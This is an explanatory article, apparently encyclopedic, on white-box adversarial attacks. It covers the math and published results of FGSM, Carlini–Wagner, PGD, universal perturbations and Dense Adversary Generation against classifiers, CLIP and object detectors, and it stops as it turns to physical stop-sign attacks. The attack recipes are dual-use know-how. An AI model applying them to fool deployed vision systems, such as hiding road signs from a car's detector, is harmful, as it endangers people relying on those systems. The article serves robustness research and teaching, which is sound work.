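# White-box adversarial attacks on object recognition, image captioning, machine translation and graph learning

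## What is a white-box adversarial attack?

In a white-box adversarial attack, someone who knows a trained machine-learning model's architecture and learned parameters uses them to make the model fail. The attacker computes how the output responds to each part of the input, then finds a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that produces a wrong output or one the attacker chose beforehand. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Early attacks of this kind, from 2004 on, targeted simple spam filters. In 2013 researchers began attacking neural networks that classify images, and within a few years they were also attacking object detectors, image-captioning systems, machine translation systems and models that learn from graphs (networks of linked items).

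For example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, gave a photograph of a roadside stop sign to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system from 2015. Its top caption was "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." They then took the system's caption for another photograph, picked at random, and computed the changes to the stop sign photograph's pixels that would produce that caption instead. The altered photograph looked the same, but its top caption was now "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed," and the second and third captions also described the bear.

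### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its parameters, or weights, and training sets them; the architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation in which they appear. An image classifier takes the pixel values x and calculates one raw score for each class, the logit z. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

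pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign gets logits of 5 for "stop sign", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "teddy bear". The probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss L is a single number that measures how bad this output is, given the right answer y. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. The loss is about 0.07 in this example, and would be about 3 if the probability of "stop sign" fell to 0.05.

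The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one number in the calculation went up slightly while the others stayed put. Training and attacking both use it, on different numbers. With θ for the parameters and η for a small step size, one step of each looks like this:

training: θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ (the input stays fixed)

attack: x ← x + η · ∂L/∂x (the parameters stay fixed)

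Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on a given image, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how the loss changes with the weights or with the image. It can therefore supply the gradients for both training and the attack, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. An attacker who has the weights can use the same software that trained the model.

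It is easy to see why the weights matter so much. A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, g(x) = w·x + b, and the gradient of that score is just w. Whoever holds the weights can read off which words to remove. For a neural network with one hidden layer, the formula is longer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that the team put online in 2017, derived it as

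∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

where hₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. Every factor on the right is either a weight or a value that follows from the weights and the input. Someone who has the parameters can calculate the slope exactly; someone who lacks them has to estimate it.

### The attacker's problem

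Write δ for the change to the input and S for the set of changes that the rules permit. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong output will do, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

In a targeted attack the attacker has a particular output t in mind, and the problem is to

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) over all δ in S.

In the stop sign example, t was a whole sentence. The same two lines describe attacks on detectors, translators and graph models, each with a different input, loss and set S. The meaning of "targeted" varies between papers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses the word only for attacks on particular samples or users, and calls an attack with a chosen output "error-specific". Graph papers often call an attack targeted because the attacker picked one node, even if any wrong label for that node counts as success.

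Another way to set up the problem is to look for the smallest change that works. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) minimised the length of the change, subject to the conditions that the classifier gave the chosen label and every pixel kept a valid value. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance and pushed the classifier's score as far as possible within it, arguing that a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli later argued that the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor measure of its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary. They recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change. An average minimum distance and a success rate at a fixed limit therefore measure different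 things and are not interchangeable.

In practice, neither version can be solved exactly for a large network. The loss surface has many local minima, and a search that follows the gradient can stop in one of them even when a better change exists elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues described such searches ending in flat regions far from any training data, where the attack might fail. They added a term to the objective that pulled the search towards known legitimate samples, though the attacker might then have to make more changes.

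### Budgets and measures of success

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the input. For images, it is usually a cap on a norm, which measures the size of the change δ. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the three norms in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. If the changes to three values are 3, −4 and 0, these norms are 4, 5 and 2 respectively. A cap on ℓ∞ allows small changes to every pixel value, while a cap on ℓ0 allows large changes to a few.

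For text and graphs, the attacker's budget is a count of changes. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) allows the attacker to alter at most a fifth of the characters when the aim is to remove or replace a particular word. It also bars edits that produce another word in the vocabulary. Changing German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, should change the translation, so it exposes no fault. For graphs, *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) gives the budget of Nettack, a well-known attack, as a whole number Δ that caps the total number of changed node features and links. All these limits assume that a change within the budget leaves the right answer the same.

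The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal within the rules. The rate depends heavily on what counts as reaching the goal. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label is enough. Chen and colleagues required the caption to match the chosen sentence word for word, and reported success on 95.8% of 1,000 images. Their method penalised the ℓ2 size of the change but did not cap it.

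Captioning and translation systems of this period are encoder–decoder models. The encoder turns the image or source sentence into vectors, and the decoder generates the output one word at a time, computing new logits over the whole vocabulary for each word. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per word, and the attacker can use that sum as the loss.

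An attack on a model that outputs free text can also partly succeed. BLEU, a standard score for translations, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Some papers report it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. A fall in BLEU against the correct translation shows damage, and a high BLEU against the attacker's chosen sentence shows that the attack came close to producing it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also use BLEU to judge attacks meant to delete one word from a translation. They compare the remaining overlap with what a perfect deletion would leave, so an attack that turns the rest of the sentence into gibberish scores badly.

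### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge. A black-box attacker has almost no knowledge and can at most send queries and observe the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, while other definitions require only knowledge of the model and its parameters. This difference seldom matters for an attack on a trained model, because the gradient with respect to the input depends on the weights, not on the data that produced them.

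An attacker with partial knowledge of a target model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, compute adversarial examples on it with full access, and try them on the target. Examples that also work on the target are said to transfer. Nettack works this way. In the setting that *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* describes, the attacker has the graph, the node features and the true labels but doesn't know the target's architecture or parameters, so the attacker computes the changes on a simplified linear model. Nettack is therefore a grey-box attack, even though its computation on the surrogate is white-box.

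*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for using the same labels of this kind for different assumptions. The survey by Xu and colleagues, for example, defines a grey-box attacker as one with full access while training a generator of adversarial examples and no access afterwards.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. The stop-sign attack was an evasion attack, since it left Show-and-Tell's parameters unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that training produces faulty parameters.

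### Why researchers grant the attacker full knowledge

The main argument for assuming white-box access is that it approximates the worst case, which random testing hardly touches, even though few real attackers start with a complete copy of the system they want to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an adversary who searches for one may find it at once. The paper also appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. The system may still rely on a small, replaceable secret, such as a key.

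A weak attack can make a detector look robust. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear form, which they thought was hard to invert, but their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group, with Šrndić and Laskov now among the co-authors, instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier and evaded PDF malware detectors easily.

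A white-box test can also overestimate robustness. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this in terms of bounds. If a white-box attack breaks 40 inputs out of 100, the model is robust on at most 60, and perhaps fewer, because a better search might break more. Attackers with less access should break no more than 40, but only if the white-box attack is a good one. Some defences distort the gradient so that a search along it fails, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can get round this by querying the model from outside or by choosing a different loss. They therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

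Attackers also have full access to many models because developers publish the weights. Chen and colleagues, for example, attacked a publicly available pre-trained copy of Show-and-Tell. In 2019, Xu and colleagues wrote that designers usually keep their models' parameters private, which made black-box attacks more practical. But NIST now observes that organisations increasingly build on pre-trained models, and that this raises their exposure.

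People who attack deployed systems do not necessarily compute gradients. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images. The main reason for white-box testing is measurement, which would justify it even if no criminal ever ran such an attack.

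### From spam filters to graphs

Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Gradient attacks on neural networks date from 2013, when two groups developed them independently. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, attacked support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks, on handwritten digits and PDF malware. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They found that imperceptible changes to a picture were enough to change a network's answer for every sample they tried on the networks they studied, though they had expected that the changes would need to be visible. They also coined the term "adversarial example".

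The other tasks followed in 2017 and 2018. ShapeShifter, an early attack on object detectors, had to fool the classification in many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once, which NIST rates as harder than fooling a classifier. Chen and colleagues presented their adversarial examples as the first for image captioning. Earlier work on machine translation used black-box methods such as random typos, and Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced gradient-based attacks in 2018.

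In the same year, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) introduced Nettack, which attacks graph neural networks in both evasion and poisoning forms. These networks label a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. A month later, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning for an attacker who gets only predicted labels, genetic algorithms for one who also gets confidence scores, and gradient methods for one who can see inside the model.

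## How does a gradient turn into a misclassified image?

A linear classifier shows how a gradient attack works. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and gives a photograph a score of +1.0. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "not a stop sign". As with the spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change takes 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 off the score. The 1,000 changes together take off 1.5, so the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier gives the wrong label.

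Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.03, about half the changes raise the score and the other half lower it, so they largely cancel out. The total change in the score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.0015, or about 0.05. It would have to fall about 21 standard deviations below its average to push the score below zero.

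Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the score can move by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though the cap on each input stays the same. With 100 inputs, the score of the classifier above would have fallen by 0.15 and its label would not have changed. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the attack on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

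For a linear model, no other change within the same cap does more damage. A deep network is harder to attack because its gradient changes with the image, so the gradient at the original image is reliable only for small changes. The attacks below differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient and how they keep the change small.

### The L-BFGS search

For a classifier f, an image x, a change r and a chosen label l, the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues is

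minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values. The first condition is hard to work with, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for the chosen label, which changes smoothly:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first term keeps the change small, the second favours classifying the image as l, and the constant c balances the two. Szegedy and colleagues solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, which uses gradients from successive steps to estimate how the function curves and keeps every variable within fixed bounds. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, where any local minimum is also the global one, but for a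 neural network it gives only an approximation.

They ran it on AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified all the published examples, which they picked at random, as "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels out of 255.

On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they compared the attack with random noise. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Even with noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, accuracy was still 51%. The network was therefore stable against random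 changes but not against changes in a few particular directions, as in the linear example.

The attack had to run a full optimisation on every image for each value of c that the attacker tried, which made it impractical to produce adversarial examples in bulk, for instance to train on them.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the attack to one gradient calculation. Close to the original image, the loss is roughly linear. If g is its gradient and η is the change to the image, then

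L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

When no entry of η may exceed ε, the sum is largest if every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and discards its size, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This makes full use of an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately.

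With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model built from units that output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits even after a change this large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

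The change can be much smaller on ImageNet photographs. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM with ε = 0.007, it classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. This ε corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

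FGSM works well only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole distance ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that this often holds for small ε, where FGSM produces nearly the same images as stronger attacks. For larger ε, they found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single step along that gradient cannot reach. FGSM still cut the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3 in their tests. But a model that resists FGSM may be easy to fool with a better search.

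Alexey Kurakin and colleagues developed an iterative version that takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the total change to ε.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the search for the smallest change and improved each part of it. They wanted a stronger test for proposed defences, because earlier attacks often failed to find adversarial examples that did exist. The ℓ2 version of their attack, for an image x and a target class t, is

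minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The function f measures how far the target class is behind the strongest rival. In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "stop sign", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "teddy bear". If the target is "teddy bear", f starts at 5 − 1 = 4 and reaches 0 when the target draws level with the highest rival. With κ = 0, going further brings no benefit, so the search can concentrate on making the change smaller. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by that margin, which gives a more confident mistake.

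The choice of loss affects both how often an attack succeeds and how much it must change the image. Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions on MNIST, with targets chosen at random among the wrong labels. The logit margin and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, both succeeded on every image, but the average ℓ2 change was 3.47 with the logit margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Three functions based on the softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images.

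They explain that along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at first and then steep. If the loss depends on the probability, c has to be very large for the search to move at all. Once the probability starts to climb, the same c is far too large, and the search moves toward the target label and does little to keep the change small. A loss based on logits avoids this because its slope stays roughly constant along the line.

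The second improvement concerns valid pixel values. If an optimiser simply clips a pixel that goes outside the range from 0 to 1, the clipping interferes with methods that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping happens inside the loss function, a pixel far outside the range has a slope of zero and can get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

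and searched over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value w takes. The attacker can then use any ordinary optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which is also a common choice for training networks, because it converged fastest.

The third part is the search for c. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it changed the image more than necessary. The best value was usually the smallest one that worked, which was found by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The comparison of loss functions used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM needs only one step. Even so, none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

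*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also adapts its ℓ2 attack to the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ0 attack first lets every pixel change, then repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack and freezes the pixel that contributes least, until the ℓ2 attack fails on the pixels that remain. The ℓ∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fit under it. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the optimiser shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows.

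Carlini and Wagner tested all three on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with Inception v3 as the ImageNet classifier. Every targeted attack succeeded. They set no limit on the size of the change, so the informative figure is how large the changes had to be. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ results compare with the sign methods as follows, with the average largest change on a scale from 0 to 1 in brackets:

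| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative sign method | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

If the attacker will accept any wrong label, a single gradient step works as well as thousands and requires a change of about one brightness level out of 255. If the attacker wants a particular label, a single step almost always fails, whatever its size. Most of the improvement comes from recomputing the gradient after each step. The Carlini–Wagner method further reduces the change needed, by a factor of about two or three for the hardest labels. Its ℓ0 version, which minimizes the number of pixels changed, reached a randomly chosen label by altering an average of 410 of the image's 89,401 pixels.

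Larger images also needed smaller changes. For a random target, the ℓ∞ attack needed an average change of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. This fits the ε·m·n arithmetic, since an MNIST image has 784 inputs and an Inception v3 image has 268,203. But it doesn't prove that input size is the cause, because the models and images differ in many other ways, and Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing models directly.

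Other researchers soon confirmed the success rates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that both the iterative sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack had a 100% success rate against 11 networks: four trained on MNIST, four on CIFAR and three on ImageNet, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the fixed budget of FGSM and the repeated steps of the iterative version, and started the search from a random point within the budget. One step of projected gradient descent, or PGD, is

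xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each pixel. If a pixel starts at 100 out of 255 and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 to train on CIFAR-10. Without clipping, those steps could move the pixel 14 levels in one direction, but clipping stops it at 92 or 108. If the sign of the gradient changes between steps, the value can move back the other way.

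Despite its name, untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. The attacker can also use PGD with another objective. In one of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used it with Carlini and Wagner's logit-margin loss.

Like any search that follows the gradient, PGD can stop in a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The searches ended in many different places. The angles between pairs of endpoints were close to 90 degrees, and the distances were about those expected for random points within the budget. But the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, so the starting point hardly affected the loss a search reached.

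From this they conjectured that PGD is about as good as any attack that uses only gradients, and that a network able to withstand it should withstand the others too. They added that a few isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient searches seldom find them, and they had tested only small images and networks they had trained. Still, researchers had practical reasons to treat PGD as a standard test, since it is simple, its budget is explicit, and rerunning it from new starting points gives some check on whether the first search failed by bad luck.

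PGD measures the accuracy that remains at a fixed budget, while the Carlini–Wagner attack estimates the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A fixed budget needs to be chosen carefully. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could recognise, so the reported accuracy only showed that FGSM was a weak attack.

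### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new change for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single change v can fool a classifier on most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x, if x + v still gets the original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes x + v over the decision boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget. It repeats this pass through the set until v fools the desired share of the images. It finds each extra change with DeepFool, an existing method that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes.

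Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet images changed the labels of 77.8% of the 50,000 validation images for VGG-19 and 93.7% for VGG-F, with four other networks in between. No pixel value could change by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest value in an image is about 250. These figures include label changes on images that the network had already misclassified, so they are not error rates. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images.

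A universal perturbation needs a larger budget than one made for a single image. The cap of 10 was about ten times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to cause a mistake on an individual ImageNet image, although the cap was chosen in advance and a smaller one might also have worked. But the attacker needs the model's gradients only while preparing v, and can then attack each image by adding v to it.

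GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered images to a few dominant labels out of 1,000 classes, although the algorithm had not been told to target those labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Processing the training images in a different order produced a different perturbation that also worked, so each network has many such perturbations.

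### White-box attacks on newer vision models

Most of these results come from networks that are now about a decade old. Many image classifiers today use large pretrained models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions and released in 2021. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns the image into a vector, turns a short text for each class name into another vector, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The similarities serve as logits and have gradients with respect to the pixels, so the old attacks work unchanged.

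Researchers still use these attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests with PGD at 10 and 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, which is a standard combination of several attacks. It computes them all against an undefended CLIP, with main budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255.

Undefended CLIP models have almost no resistance to white-box attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that 100 steps of PGD reduced ImageNet accuracy from 69.6% to 0.0% for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, and from 64.4% to 0.0% with ViT-B/32. Both encoders are transformers, a type of network that did not exist when the first attacks appeared. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, an older convolutional design, ten steps reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 0.0%. Accuracy under attack never exceeded 0.4% on four variants of ImageNet, which consist of hard-to-classify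 photographs, a newly collected test set, artistic renditions and sketches. Pretraining on a large, varied collection of images made CLIP better at recognising unusual pictures, but it did not protect the model from an attacker who has its weights.

These figures include images that CLIP already misclassified before the attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) excludes such errors by keeping only the images that every model in a group classifies correctly, which leaves between 513 and 686 out of 1,000, depending on the group. Every model then starts at 100% accuracy, and any loss comes from the attack. The paper uses one run of 50 PGD steps, with a budget of 8/255 for its ℓ∞ tests. A single run takes little enough compute to compare many models, but running the attack from more starting points could lower the scores.

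The way a model learns has some effect on its robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven models trained on images without human labels and one trained on labelled images. The self-supervised models were generally more robust on ImageNet. Most of that advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model for a new task, and it was also smaller in segmentation and object detection. A self-supervised model can be more robust than its supervised counterpart and still be easy to attack.

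*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a partial exception. It tested detectors that decide whether an image is real or computer-generated. Against one that used DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model from Meta, white-box PGD never succeeded on more than 62% of the images. That figure is better read as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, since a different loss, more steps or more starting points might raise it, although the paper treats PGD with full access as an empirical upper limit.

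## Can object detectors be fooled, on screen and in the street?

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so an attacker has only one decision to change. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. For a street photograph, the list might include a stop sign with a score of 0.95, a car with 0.9 and three pedestrians with lower scores. Attacks on detectors use gradients, as attacks on classifiers do, but their loss has to cover many boxes at once.

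### What a detector computes

Most of the experiments below attacked one of two detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) or YOLO v2 (2016). Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A first network proposes regions that may contain an object, trying nine box shapes at each position in the image, and a second network classifies each region and adjusts its edges. YOLO v2 predicts boxes and classes in one pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box comes with 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for the probability that it contains any object, and 80 for the class probabilities. The detector drops a box if the object probability times the highest class probability is below a threshold, which was 0.1 in the paper's experiments.

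Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and removes the others that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 × 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

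Detectors are harder to attack because several boxes can cover the same object. If 20 boxes cover a stop sign and the attacker pushes the scores of 19 below the threshold, the detector still reports the sign from the remaining box. In Faster R-CNN, changing the image can also change which regions the first network proposes, so the second network may correctly classify regions that the attacker never considered.

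The attacker may want to make an object vanish, change its label, or make the detector report an object that isn't there. To hide a stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues minimise the highest stop-sign probability over all cells s and boxes b:

minimise max P(stop sign; s, b) over all s and b

To relabel the sign, the attacker has to keep at least one box and make the new class win in it, while making the old class lose in all the boxes around it. Creating a sign takes only one box. Eykholt and colleagues first raise a box's object probability to 0.2 and then raise its stop-sign probability. Once the stop-sign probability passes 0.5, the product of the two exceeds the threshold of 0.1 and the detector reports a sign.

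### Dense Adversary Generation

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked all of a detector's candidate boxes together. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), first collects region proposals from Faster R-CNN. Non-maximum suppression normally removes proposals whose IoU with a better one exceeds 0.70, which leaves about 300 per image. Xie and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.90 and got about 3,000. The proposals are then so dense that almost any new box on the altered image is within a few pixels of one already attacked. From these, DAG keeps the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a confidence above 0.1.

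Next, DAG draws a random pairing of classes for each image, so that every dog proposal might get the wrong label "train" and every car proposal the wrong label "sofa". For proposals t₁ to t_N in an image X, the loss is

L(X) = Σₙ [ z_right(X, tₙ) − z_wrong(X, tₙ) ]

where z_right is the logit of the proposal's correct class and z_wrong is the logit of its assigned wrong class. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, DAG works with differences between logits, but it adds them up over the proposals. Each round has three steps:

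1. Find the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for these proposals only, and reverse it to get a direction r that lowers the loss.
3. Scale r so that its largest entry is 0.5, or half a brightness level out of 255, and add it to the image.

The algorithm stops when no proposal has its correct label, or after 150 rounds. The paper gives average run lengths for two detectors, both between 41 and 47 rounds. Fewer than 1% of images still had correctly labelled proposals after 150 rounds.

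Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes of object. They measured mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision combines the share of real objects that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, over all confidence thresholds. The mAP is the mean over the classes, here in per cent. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, with two underlying networks and two training sets:

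| Network and training data | Original images | After DAG | Same changes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column shows the results of shuffling the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. Shuffling keeps the size of the changes but destroys their arrangement, and it lowered mAP by less than half a point. As in the experiment with random noise on handwritten digits, the damage came from the direction of the change. DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation, but the ones it found were small, with a root-mean-square size of less than one brightness level. Detectors trained on more data were more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack.

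### Do printed stop signs fool a detector?

DAG edits the image file after the camera has taken it. Someone who wants to fool a passing car's detector can change a road sign but not the file, and the car's camera will capture the sign from many distances and angles and in different light. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues showed that some printed adversarial images still fooled a classifier, but they photographed the prints without varying the viewpoint.

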